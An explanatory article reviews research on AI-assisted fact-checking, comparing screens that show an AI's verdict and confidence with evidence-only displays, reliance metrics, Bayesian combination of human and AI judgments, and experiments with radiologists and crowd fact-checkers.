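# Showing or withholding an AI verdict and its confidence when people check facts

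## What fact-checkers are shown and how their reliance is measured

AI-assisted fact-checking means judging whether a factual claim is true with help from a language model, usually one that can search the web. The model can find sources, read them and reach a verdict by itself, labeling the claim true or false, or supported or unsupported. In many settings a person still makes the final decision, so the tool's designers must choose whether to show that person the verdict, the model's confidence in it, the sources or some combination, and whether to do so before or after the person has formed an opinion. Experiments have produced different results about which display works best, partly because researchers count mistakes in different ways.

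### From a long answer to one claim

A chatbot's answer can mix true and false claims. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, collected model answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. The average answer contained 11.3 separate claims. Of the claims that the evidence settled, 21% were false.

One of the questions was whether it is free to call an ambulance in Japan. A model replied that there is normally a fee and gave the number to dial. To check a reply like this, software first extracts a single claim and rewrites it so that it makes sense alone, replacing pronouns with names and restoring missing dates. Here the claim was "Calling an ambulance in Japan normally incurs a fee." A search then retrieves pages that might confirm or refute the claim. Niwa and colleagues kept up to ten pages per claim, all from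 government, news and other vetted sites. One of these pages stated that ambulance users pay nothing, so the claim is false.

In that project, people judged each claim from scratch, at about $7.50 per claim, or roughly $85 for an average answer. In an AI-assisted check, a model first reads the retrieved pages and might return "refuted" with a confidence score of 95%, which a person then accepts or overrides. Current systems can return more. The one in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) produces a verdict, a stance and confidence for each passage, the passages it cites and a written justification. If the reply fails certain checks, such as whether the evidence covers what the claim asserts, a program replaces the verdict with "not enough information".

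### Who makes the final decision

Some fact-checkers are paid raters whose labels AI companies use to train models and to measure how often models get facts wrong. *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), recruited raters through the online platform Prolific to judge 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's language model. A model trained on a rater's mistaken label can learn to repeat a falsehood or avoid the truth. If raters copy an AI's verdict, the company also pays for independent judgments it does not get. DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) raises this concern about raters who receive a persuasive explanation and always defer to it.

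Professional fact-checkers at organizations such as Snopes and Full Fact publish their conclusions, so their mistakes reach readers under the organization's name. Wrongly rating a true statement "false" also harms whoever made it. Fact-checkers need to know where information comes from. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) describes source credibility as a critical part of their decisions, and as hard to build into software because it is so subjective.

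Ordinary readers also check facts when they wonder whether a chatbot has told them the truth. Nobody reviews their decision, and they face the consequences of a mistake themselves. For example, someone who believes that ambulances charge a fee may hesitate to call one. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on searching for information with chatbots, 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool. Some still over-relied on the chatbot, in certain cases by asking it to confirm its own answer.

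Most of the evidence comes from people without special training. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice across many kinds of task, and 20 of them used novices. Results from crowd workers may hold for paid raters, who often come from the same platforms, but they are a weaker guide to how journalists in a newsroom would respond.

### The parts of the screen and their order

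One of the claims Warren and colleagues showed participants was that a windmill can never generate as much energy as was used to build it. Below the claim, participants saw the AI's verdict (false), its certainty (31%), an explanation and two boxes that opened the evidence documents.

The verdict is the model's label for the claim. The confidence score is the model's estimate of the probability that its verdict is correct. Evidence is text from the sources, while an explanation is text the model generates to support its verdict. An evidence-only display shows sources or search results without the verdict, score or explanation.

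In practice, these categories overlap. Jain and colleagues' evidence-only screen showed quotations that the AI had selected, so the AI still influenced what people read. Evidence can also contain its own verdict. One of the windmill documents had a headline that flatly contradicted the claim, so anyone who opened it learned a fact-checker's conclusion along with the facts. Niwa and colleagues excluded two fact-checking sites from their searches for this reason.

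Confidence scores also need to be read with caution, because designers compute them in different ways. Jain and colleagues ran their model 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted replies, and took the share of the remaining replies that agreed with the most common verdict. Warren and colleagues derived theirs from how evenly the model spread its probability between "true" and "false". This second score is hard to interpret. If 31% confidence in a "false" verdict meant a 31% chance that the verdict was correct, "true" would have been more likely, and the model should have chosen it.

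The designer also chooses when the verdict appears. In a concurrent design, it appears along with the claim. In a judge-first design, the person records a judgment, then sees the verdict and may revise. A screen could also present the evidence first and show the verdict only if the person asks for it. Order matters because of anchoring, in which people shift their judgment toward a value they have already seen by more than the information in it justifies. The usual concern is that people will anchor on the AI's verdict, but Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) note in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that in a judge-first design people may instead anchor on their own first guess.

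Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 studies used a judge-first procedure at least once and only four used a concurrent one. The judge-first procedure is practical for researchers because several popular measures compare a person's first answer with their last. But as Schoeffer and colleagues point out, in many real decisions people make no independent judgment before they see the AI's output. Much of the research therefore measures people in a situation that many users of these tools never encounter.

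### When an answer counts as correct

Accuracy is the share of final judgments that match a reference label. The reference label is also someone's judgment, and its reliability depends on the material. In *NewsBench* (2026), which tests AI news reporting, experts checking claims reached an agreement score of 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Niwa and colleagues had two more annotators relabel 50 claims, and all the labels matched on 94% of them. Those annotators were given the deciding passage, which made their task easier than if they had had to find it.

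With 21% of claims false, a person who marks every claim "supported" would be 79% accurate without checking anything. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracy on true claims with the accuracy on false ones. This person would score 100% on true claims and 0% on false ones, for a balanced accuracy of 50%, which is what random guessing would average.

Calibration is how closely an AI's stated confidence matches the share of its verdicts that turn out correct. If a model is well calibrated, about 70 of every 100 verdicts with a score of 70% are right. Jain and colleagues' AI came fairly close. It was right on 87.7% of all sentences but on only 60.5% of the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower. A well-calibrated score can still be useless for finding mistakes. For example, a model that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% for every claim is perfectly calibrated,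 but its score is the same for right and wrong verdicts.

Complementarity means that the person and the AI together are more accurate than either alone. Schoeffer and colleagues require only that the combination be more accurate than the AI alone. The two standards differ only when the unaided person is more accurate than the AI.

### Following the AI too much or too little

Over-reliance means accepting the model's verdict when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. The simplest way to measure them is to split the claims by whether the AI was right and report the two groups separately. Warren and colleagues' participants used the AI's prediction 73% of the time when it was correct and 36% of the time when it was wrong. These figures need careful interpretation because the alternative to using the prediction was to "do more research". Someone who declined a correct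 prediction had postponed the decision, which is less bad than getting it wrong.

People make mistakes without an AI's help, so the AI doesn't cause every error that assisted raters make. On the low-confidence sentences that Jain and colleagues' AI got wrong, raters working alone were also wrong 38.5% of the time. Jain and colleagues therefore counted over-reliance only where assisted raters did worse than unassisted ones on the sentences the AI got wrong. This measure also works for an evidence-only screen, where there is no verdict to accept. Their count of under-reliance has no such correction. It includes every wrong answer on a sentence the AI got right, even though raters would have made some of those errors without the AI.

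In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) proposed two finer measures that compare each person's answer before and after the advice.

- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR):** of the cases where the person started out wrong and the AI was right, the share in which the person ended up right.
- **Relative self-reliance (RSR):** of the cases where the person started out right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person ended up right.

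Relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) both run from 0 to 1, and someone who uses advice perfectly scores 1 on each. The measures exclude cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because a shared answer doesn't show whether the person relied on the AI. Ten of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review use RAIR and nine use RSR.

RSR and RAIR mean little in isolation, as Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment shows. About 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with advice from a simple text classifier, a much older kind of AI than today's language models. The researchers picked 16 reviews so that the advice was wrong on half of them. When the advice came without explanations, RSR was 72% and RAIR was 30%. The researchers took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice.

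There were only two possible answers, so an RAIR of 30% means that people switched to the AI's answer 30% of the time when it was right, and an RSR of 72% means that they switched 28% of the time when it was wrong. They usually kept their own answer, and were about equally likely to do so whether the AI was right or wrong. When the advice came with highlighted words as an explanation, the switching rates became 39% and 31%. People were then slightly better at telling right advice from wrong, but their final accuracy was still only 56%.

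In a newer experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. The rate at which they overrode wrong advice went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. These two results also need to be read together, because the paper found no sign that people had become better at telling good advice from bad.

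Reliance percentages from different studies can also have different denominators. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), on people and AIs answering questions together, reports an over-reliance rate of just 1.7%. The denominator is all the times people were initially correct, including those when the AI was also correct and could not have misled them. RSR leaves those cases out, so the same behavior would look considerably worse on that measure.

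### A worked example with 100 claims

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI is right on 80 of 100 claims. One group sees its verdict and correctly judges 95% of the claims the AI gets right and 25% of those it gets wrong, which makes 76 + 5 = 81 correct answers. A second group sees only the evidence, and its rates for those two sets of claims are 85% and 60%, which makes 68 + 12 = 80.

The two screens lead to almost the same total accuracy but very different mistakes. In the verdict group, 15 of the 19 errors are on claims the AI also got wrong, so the human check mostly fails to catch the AI's errors. In the evidence-only group, 8 of the 20 errors are on such claims, and the other 12 are on claims the AI got right. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) reports a similar pattern with real people. Explanations raised their reliance on an AI's answers and retrieved passages lowered it,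 while neither hurt accuracy.

The pattern of errors matters when several people check the same claim, as paid raters often do. If three people vote on each claim, with the rates above applying to every claim and each person erring independently, the verdict group would get about 82.5 claims right and the evidence-only group about 88. Voting corrects a mistake only when most voters avoid it. The real gain would be smaller, since people who read the same sources tend to make mistakes on the same claims.

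The comparison also depends heavily on the AI's accuracy, *p*. If the four rates stay fixed, the verdict group's accuracy is 0.95*p* + 0.25(1 − *p*), and the evidence-only group's is 0.85*p* + 0.60(1 − *p*). The verdict group is 10 points more accurate on claims the AI gets right and 35 points less accurate on claims it gets wrong. The two groups are equally accurate when 0.10*p* = 0.35(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 0.35/0.45, or about 78%.

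| AI accuracy | Verdict shown | Evidence only | AI with no human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 67% | 75% | 60% |
| 78% | 79% | 79% | 78% |
| 80% | 81% | 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 88% | 82.5% | 90% |

When the AI is weak, people who see only the evidence are much more accurate than those who see the verdict screen. When the AI is strong, the verdict-screen group is more accurate. But once the AI's accuracy passes about 83%, both groups are less accurate than they would be if they accepted every AI verdict, as the last column shows.

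The relevant accuracy is the AI's accuracy on the claims people actually see, which may be far below its overall average. Jain and colleagues' AI was right 87.7% of the time overall, and at that level the verdict screen leads by 86% to 82% under the invented rates. If people see only the low-confidence sentences, where the same AI was right 60.5% of the time, the evidence-only screen leads by 75% to 67%. The drop can be steeper, as in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), which goes beyond fact-checking. There, the AI was right on 46 of the 122 low-confidence test items sent to humans.

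All of this assumes that people behave the same way however accurate the AI is, which probably isn't true. Schoeffer and colleagues cite earlier research in which people quickly came to over-rely on automation that performed well and under-relied on automation that performed badly. If that holds for fact-checking, people who see verdicts from a better AI will catch a smaller share of its errors, and the 25% in the example will shrink as *p* rises. The tie at 78% would then move, and a researcher who measured the four rates at one level of AI accuracy could not safely use them to predict which option would do better at another.

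## The case for showing the AI verdict and its confidence

By the time a claim reaches a person, the AI has usually reached a verdict on it. Showing that verdict costs almost nothing, and reading it takes a second or two. The argument for showing it, along with its confidence score, has three premises:

1. The verdict and score carry information about whether the claim is true, beyond what the person already knows.
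2. Someone who makes ideal use of information is never worse off, on average, for getting more of it for free.
3. Real people use the information well enough to benefit too.

If all three premises hold, hiding the verdict makes people less accurate. It also wastes their time when they have to work out something the AI could have shown them. The premise about ideal use is a mathematical result. Whether the verdict adds anything new, and whether people use it well, depends on the people, the AI and the sources each has used.

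### Free information and the ideal checker

Suppose 60% of the claims in a batch are true and a person knows nothing else about them. The best they can do is mark every claim true, which makes them right 60% of the time. Then a calibrated AI reports a 90% chance of truth for half the claims and a 30% chance for the other half. The person marks the first half true and the rest false, and is right on 90% of the first half and 70% of the second, or 80% overall. If the AI had reported 70% and 50% instead, the person would have had no reason to change any answer, and accuracy would have stayed at 60%. Accuracy can't fall below 60% on average, because the person can always ignore the AI.

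The general proof is usually credited to I. J. Good, who published it in 1967. Torsell (2024) points out in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that Hosiasson anticipated it in 1931, as did Frank Ramsey in an unpublished note.

In the 1950s the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source of information is better than another for every possible decision. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the result as three equivalent conditions. First, the worse source is a noisy version of the better one, so anyone with the better source could produce the worse one by scrambling it. Second, every strategy available with the worse source is also available with the better one. Third, every ideal decision-maker finds the better source at least as useful, whatever their prior beliefs and possible losses. Removing the verdict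 or the confidence score from a screen is a simple kind of scrambling, so an ideal checker would never object to seeing both alongside the evidence.

But the theorem supports showing the verdict less strongly than it first seems to. If the AI based its verdict only on the passages on the screen, the verdict adds no information to them, and an ideal reader who had studied them all would learn nothing from it. The verdict helps only if the AI used information that isn't on the screen, or if the person lacks the time or skill to get everything out of the evidence. Both are common in practice.

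The case for showing the verdict and its confidence also depends on their not changing what else the person finds out. Someone who stops searching after seeing "false, 90%" relies on the AI's verdict instead of what they would have found. That may be sensible when searching is slow, but it can make their judgments less accurate.

### How to combine two judgments

An ideal checker doesn't simply adopt the AI's view. If the person and the AI have reached their estimates independently, there is an exact rule for combining them. It uses odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, and the logit, which is the natural logarithm of the odds:

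logit(p) = logit(p_human) + logit(p_AI) − logit(prior)

Here p is the combined probability that the claim is true, and the prior is the share of such claims that are true. The person's and the AI's estimates each include the prior, so adding them counts it twice, and the last term subtracts it once. "Independently" means that among true claims, the person's estimate doesn't help predict the AI's, and the same goes for false claims.

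Suppose the prior is even, a person thinks a claim is 60% likely to be true, and a calibrated AI puts it at 10%, which is a verdict of "false" with 90% confidence. The person's odds that the claim is true are 1.5 and the AI's are 1/9. The even prior has odds of 1, so it changes nothing, and multiplying the other two gives odds of 1/6, or a probability of about 14%. The person should switch to "false", with slightly less confidence than the AI.

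A person who had started at 95% should not switch. Their odds of 19 multiplied by 1/9 give about 2.1, or 68% true.

The rule also shows why the score matters. If the AI had put the claim at 45% instead of 10%, its verdict would still be "false", but the person who started at 60% should end at 55% and keep their answer. Someone who sees only the word "false" can't tell these two cases apart.

Depending on the prior, combining a person's estimate with the AI's can give a probability lower than either. If 65% of claims are true, a person who says 60% has found slight evidence against the claim. Combining that with the AI's estimate of 10% gives about 8%. Few people would do this calculation in their heads, and the result will be wrong anyway if the AI's score is badly calibrated.

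### When the person and the AI read the same page

The rule fails when both estimates come from the same source. Suppose a person and an AI read the same news article and each conclude that a claim is 80% likely to be true. With an even prior, the rule multiplies odds of 4 by 4, which gives a probability of 94%. But the second estimate adds no new evidence, so if both read the article correctly, the right answer is still 80%.

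In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) studied this mistake mathematically and called it correlation neglect. In their model, a person estimates an unknown number from a set of small clues, and the AI has its own set. The key quantity is the overlap, λ, the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. A person who reasons ideally gains from the AI as long as it has some new clues, but one who treats the AI as independent counts the shared clues twice and can end up with a worse estimate than without the AI.

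Their equations imply that this harm requires two conditions. The person must already have more than half of the AI's clues (a share called λ), and the AI must have less than (2λ − 1) times as much information as the person, counting the person's prior knowledge. If the overlap is 80%, for example, the AI does harm when it has less than 60% of the person's information and helps when it has more. When both conditions hold, the best design hides the AI's output.

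Independent evidence from an AI can be worth far more than the AI's accuracy suggests. In one example, a disease affects 0.1% of patients. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from either alone means only a 6.5% chance of disease, which might not justify treatment. If the two are independent, flags from both mean an 83% chance.

Besides double counting information, people can overreact to it. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) notes that those who do can fare worse with the information than without it, even when they have just two options, because they give up a good default too easily. The case for showing the verdict therefore depends on how people actually behave.

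### Radiologists with and without AI predictions

Like fact-checkers, radiologists who use AI know things it doesn't and must decide how much weight to give its output. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2023) reports a study in which 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays of past patients. They sometimes also saw an AI's probability for each condition, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI was a 2019 image classifier trained on about 224,000 X-rays, with no access to the histories. The researchers measured accuracy against the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

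The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to the AI's, but didn't improve their average accuracy. Clinical histories, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%. The AI's predictions helped when they showed high confidence that a condition was absent, and did harm when they were uncertain. Radiologists also took about 4% longer when they saw the predictions.

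Agarwal and colleagues trace this result to two errors. One is that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight. The log-odds rule gives both estimates a weight of 1, but the radiologists behaved as if the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.26 and their own 0.88. In the earlier example, these weights would combine 60% and 10% into about 45%, when the right answer is 14%.

The AI's predictions sometimes did harm because radiologists treated them as independent of their own judgment, when both were based on the same X-ray. Radiologists also gave the AI too little weight, but that error can't explain the harm. A person who moves in the right direction but stops too soon gets only part of the benefit, and any decision they change is one they should have changed.

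This can mislead radiologists. If a condition affects 10% of patients and an AI reports a 30% chance that a patient has it, that alone is a reason for more concern. But if the radiologist has already seen a worrying shadow on the X-ray, and the AI usually reports 60% for X-rays with a shadow like that, then 30% is reassuring, and a radiologist who becomes more worried has adjusted in the wrong direction. The researchers estimated that ignoring the shared evidence would point radiologists in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments. In those cases, seeing the AI's prediction did increase their error.

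Given this behavior, the best division of work left most cases to the AI alone or a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist who had seen the AI's prediction. If radiologists had combined the information correctly, many more cases would have gone to the two together. This is evidence that expertise alone doesn't ensure that people benefit from a good AI's output. It is weaker evidence about tools that also give sources or reasons, since these radiologists saw only probabilities.

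### A fact-checking experiment with 3,501 people

Agarwal and Moehring, two of the same economists, worked with Alexander Wolitzky on the most direct test of this argument in fact-checking, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025). They recruited Americans through Prolific, aiming to match the adult population by age, sex and ethnicity. In July 2024, 1,501 people checked 30 claims each. That September, another 2,000 people checked 40 claims each, eight under each of five designs.

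The claims came from FEVEROUS, a public database. Annotators wrote the claims from Wikipedia text and tables, and other annotators labeled them. The researchers removed unclear or badly written claims. Of the 41,969 that remained, 65.4% were true. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and more accurate probability estimates gave them a better chance of winning another $20.

The AI was GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model at the time, without internet access. The researchers asked it whether each claim was true or false and recorded the relative probability it gave each word. They then grouped claims with similar raw scores and replaced each score with the share of claims in its group that were actually true, so the new scores were calibrated by construction.

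Participants saw the claim, the AI's probability that it was true, a link to a Google search and a slider for their own estimate. They saw no separate verdict but could easily infer one from the probability. They read in the instructions that the AI was calibrated, and they saw the right answer after each claim. Few real tools offer such good conditions for learning how much to trust a score.

### From one curve to the best design

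A designer could show the exact probability, a rough category or nothing, and could let the AI decide some claims by itself. There are far too many combinations to test. The researchers' solution was to measure a single curve, V(x), which is how often people classify a claim correctly when the screen gives it a probability x of being true. Economists call this a sufficient statistic, because under certain assumptions it is all a designer needs to know about human behavior. The method works as follows:

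1. Show people the AI's calibrated probability for many claims, and record their accuracy at each value. This gives the curve V(x).
2. Work out the AI's own accuracy at each value. Because its probabilities are calibrated, this is the larger of x and 1 − x, so it is 80% for a claim the AI puts at either 80% or 20%.
3. To predict the effect of a vaguer display, average the probabilities of the claims it lumps together. If it gives the same signal for equal numbers of claims at 40% and 60%, people should do as well as they do when they see 50%.
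4. Check the shape of the curve. If it is convex, meaning that it sags below a straight line drawn between any two of its points, then people do better on average with the exact numbers than with a blend of them.
5. Let the AI decide wherever its own accuracy is higher than V(x), and send the other claims to people.

The main assumption is that only the average probability behind a signal matters, not the signal's wording or the mix of claims. This assumption can fail if the AI and the person find the same claims easy.

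The first group's curve was roughly convex, so exact probabilities were the best thing to show. It also crossed the AI's own accuracy twice:

| AI's probability that the claim is true | Accuracy of people who see it | Accuracy of the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 73% | 76% |
| 50% | 62% | 50% |
| 57% | 64% | 57% |
| 81% | 79% | 81% |

People were much more accurate than the AI when its confidence was low. When its confidence was high, they overruled it too often and were less accurate than it was. These effects canceled out across all claims, with people right 73.5% of the time and the AI 73.3%.

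The best policy was therefore to accept the AI's answer when its probability was below 33% or above 69%, and otherwise to show a person the exact probability and let them decide. Under this policy, people see the AI's output only when it is least informative.

### What the five designs achieved

The second group tested this policy against four others. The times below are averages over all claims, counting zero for those the AI decided.

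| Design | Accuracy | Human time per claim |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything and see no AI output | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the AI's exact probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything and see one of three AI probabilities | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| AI decides confident claims; people decide the rest without its probability | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
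| AI decides confident claims; people decide the rest with its probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

When people had to decide every claim, showing them the AI's probability raised their accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points and saved nearly four seconds a claim. The comparison group could still use Google and knew what share of the claims was true, but saw no AI-selected evidence. The result therefore supports showing the AI's probability over showing nothing from the AI, but it doesn't settle whether a probability is better than a good screen that shows only evidence.

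Precise numbers did not matter much. People in the three-level design saw 24%, 57% or 81%, for "likely false", "uncertain" or "likely true", and did as well as people who saw exact values.

The case for showing the probability becomes very weak once the AI can decide some claims alone. When the AI decided the claims it was confident about and people judged the rest without seeing a probability, accuracy was 74.7%. Showing people the probability raised accuracy to 74.9%, a difference that chance could easily explain. It also took more human time, partly because that design sent people a wider range of claims. The probability added so little because the AI was less confident about the claims that reached people, so its estimates gave them little information.

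The method predicted most of these results well, but it overestimated the benefit of showing the AI's output when people judge every claim. It predicted a gain of 5.5 to 6.2 points, but the actual gain was 3.5. This is likely because claims on which the AI is confident are also easier for people, so they needed its help less than the method assumed.

### Why people didn't gain more

The main problem here was that participants gave the AI too little influence, whereas other experiments with displayed verdicts have found people following wrong ones. To test whether people distrusted the AI or trusted themselves too much, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how each person's own findings and the AI's probability affected the final answer, and compared this with the best possible use of both.

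Overconfidence explained most of the gap. Of the claims participants rated certainly false, 29% were true, and of those they rated certainly true, 16% were false. The researchers calculated that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, out of a possible 2.2. Giving the AI the right weight without correcting it would add only 0.1 points.

In the log-odds rule, participants gave the AI's estimate a weight of about 0.8 and their own a weight of about 1.6. With these weights, a person's own 60% and the AI's 10% combine to about 25%. That is closer to the correct 14% than the radiologists' weights would give, but still too close to the person's own view. The researchers suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs are more open to advice and overrate themselves. This is only a guess, because there is just one study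 of each group and the tasks were very different.

The researchers estimated that exaggerating the AI's score to correct for this would help only if people took the display at face value. Showing 100% whenever the true figure is 75% or more would then raise accuracy to 74.7%. Once people learned what the inflated numbers meant, accuracy would drop to 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% that honest scores achieved in the first group.

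Seeing the AI's output also made people work less. The share who said they had used an outside source fell from 69% to 63%, and the share who clicked the search link from 42% to 37%. People spent about 40% less time on a claim when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI rated it at 50%. The loss of accuracy was small, however, so on these claims the drop in effort mostly saved time. The researchers estimated that people's own findings, before adding the AI's, became 2.7 points less accurate on claims that the AI rated below 25%, and hardly changed in accuracy overall.

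Participants' estimates were also fairly independent of the AI's. When participants worked without the AI, the correlation between the two was only 0.13 among true claims and 0.20 among false ones. This is plausible because GPT-4o worked from memory, while many participants read Google results and Wikipedia. A current tool that searches the web and shows people the pages it used would create much more overlap, and so a greater risk of counting the same evidence twice. The claims were politically neutral, and people with strong feelings about a claim might use the same probability quite differently.

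### With a stronger AI

In 2026, the researchers repeated their calculations for GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer OpenAI model than GPT-4o. With web search, it agreed with the database's labels on 86.4% of a sample of 5,000 claims. Its real accuracy is probably higher, because the label was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of the 20 apparent errors the researchers examined.

They ran no new experiment with people, and assumed that people would respond to a given probability as people did in 2024. On that assumption, the best policy would still send 13.9% of claims to people, but would improve on the AI alone by less than half a point. If people saw the AI's probability and decided every claim, they would be right 83.0% of the time, over three points worse than accepting every AI verdict.

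If a person has to make every decision, though, a better AI greatly strengthens the case for showing its output. Participants with no AI output were right 68.9% of the time. The estimated 83.0% would be a gain of about 14 points, four times the gain measured with GPT-4o. The actual gain could be smaller, because the same method overestimated the benefit the first time.

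## The case for showing evidence and withholding the verdict

Showing people the page the AI relied on lets them decide for themselves whether it contradicts the claim, which they can't do if they see only the word "false". But if the verdict appears beside the page, they can skip the reading and agree with it. The argument for showing only the evidence is that people with no verdict to accept must reason from the sources themselves, and may then notice the AI's mistakes.

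This doesn't contradict the theorem about free information, which applies to ideal checkers. The worry is that real people stop looking for a better answer once they have an easy one. The argument also combines two pieces of advice, to show evidence and to hide the verdict. Hiding the verdict is harder to defend and needs its own support because, unlike showing evidence, it takes something away from the person.

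### Mistakes that a reader can catch

An AI fact-checker can fail to find the page that settles a claim, or it can find the page and misread it. A person who sees the same pages has a good chance of correcting a misreading. If the AI didn't find the crucial page, the person can at best notice that it is missing and search for it themselves.

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) shows how common each failure was for an early chatbot. The researchers gave ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the ten most relevant Wikipedia passages for each of 200 claims and asked whether the claim was true. It was right on 78% of them. The passages contained every sentence needed to settle 163 of the claims, but ChatGPT still got about 32 of these wrong. It also got about 12 of the other 37 wrong. A careful reader of the same passages could therefore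 have caught nearly three-quarters of its errors.

Some of ChatGPT's errors were obvious to anyone who saw more than the verdict. For example, it labeled as false the true claim that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. Its explanation then gave a town in Massachusetts as his place of death and a cemetery in New York City as his burial place. A participant in the experiment noticed that the explanation agreed with the claim.

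Newer models are far more accurate and probably misread short passages less often, so missing or unreliable sources may now cause a larger share of the remaining errors. If so, a good evidence display has to help people judge the sources as well as read them.

### What fact-checkers want to see

Professional fact-checkers already examine the evidence themselves. For *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten fact-checkers and investigative journalists from five continents in mid-2024. The interviewees looked for primary sources such as court documents, official statistics and original videos. One avoided citing news reports because they add an interpretation. An American journalist who trains others said they would still open each source an AI cited to confirm that the AI had reported it correctly.

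Fact-checkers also have to list the links, databases and search steps they used so that readers can repeat the check. An AI verdict that nobody can retrace is of little use in a fact-check, however accurate the tool is.

Confidence scores alone did not impress the interviewees. Several didn't know how tools calculate these scores or how to interpret them, and one asked what the difference was between 65 and 74. A Polish fact-checker said a bare "70%" would make them more skeptical, but that they would welcome a reason for the doubt, such as that a source's author had often had papers retracted.

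Still, the interviewees didn't ask anyone to hide verdicts. Some used tools that estimate whether an image or recording is AI-generated, and an Indian fact-checker said they felt more confident when such a tool backed up a hunch. The interviews give good reason to show sources and reasons, but little reason to hide the verdict.

### A tool that never gives its opinion

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller imagines two friends who help with difficult decisions. Bluster always gives you an opinion about the right answer and the reasons for it, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it, but never an answer. Miller argues that decision tools should be more like Prudence, an approach he calls evaluative AI.

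The proposal draws on research into how experts decide. They use intuition to narrow the options to a few likely ones, then look for facts that support or undermine each. A recommendation can interrupt this process by fixing their attention on one answer. The usual kind of explanation doesn't help, because it covers only the facts that support the recommended answer.

Miller's example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions that highlights three plausible conditions out of seven without recommending any. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the tool lists the lesion's location, color and bleeding as evidence for it, and its asymmetric shape and itchiness as evidence against. The equivalent in fact-checking would be a screen that shows passages supporting the claim next to passages undermining it.

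Miller recommends this for decisions with fairly high stakes that people make infrequently and have time to explore. Those conditions fit a newsroom much better than a paid rater with dozens of sentences to label. Miller also admits that people who ignore recommendations and explanations may ignore evidence too, and that weighing evidence takes more mental effort.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) built and tested a version of this idea in *Towards the New XAI*. Their system used weight of evidence, which scores each fact by how much more likely it would be if a hypothesis were true than if it were false. People made more accurate decisions with it than with a recommendation or with an explanation alone, and relied on the AI less. They also under-relied on it slightly more than people who saw a recommendation, as one would expect when the system doesn't give an answer.

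### Does hiding the answer make people think?

The case for withholding the verdict rests on the assumption that people process information more carefully when they have to reach the conclusion themselves. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested this by measuring what people learned. Participants decided which of two meals contained more fat, protein, fiber or carbohydrate. Each nutrition fact came up in three questions: one to measure what the person already knew, one on which a simulated AI might help, and one to measure whether they had learned anything.

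In one experiment, the AI recommended a meal and gave a reason, such as "Avocados are a significant source of fat." In another, it gave only the reason. The reason was a plain fact, so it resembled evidence more than an argument, and people had to work out which meal it favored. The researchers measured progress as a share of the improvement still possible, so going from 50% to 75% correct would score 0.5.

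| What the AI showed | Progress with help | Progress afterward, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and reason | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Reason only | 0.42 | 0.34 |

When the same people got no AI help on a question and learned only whether they were right, their progress afterward was 0.19 in the experiment with recommendations and 0.14 in the one without. Compared with these baselines, people learned almost nothing from a reason that came with a recommendation, but a good deal from a reason on its own. A replication of the reason-only experiment gave similar results. People also learned nothing extra when they answered first and then saw the recommendation and reason.

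These results support the idea that seeing an answer discourages thought. But the simulated AI was always right, so the experiments couldn't show whether people who think harder catch more of an AI's errors. People who enjoy mental effort learned more from the reason-only screen than those who don't, scoring 0.39 versus 0.26. An evidence-only display may therefore be least helpful to the people most inclined to accept a verdict without thinking.

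A visible verdict doesn't always stop people from reading the evidence. In the 2026 experiment by Warren and colleagues, every participant saw the AI's verdict and could open two evidence documents with one click each. 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three of the 208 opened neither. In earlier studies that offered links to outside sites, people followed them 10% to 28% of the time.

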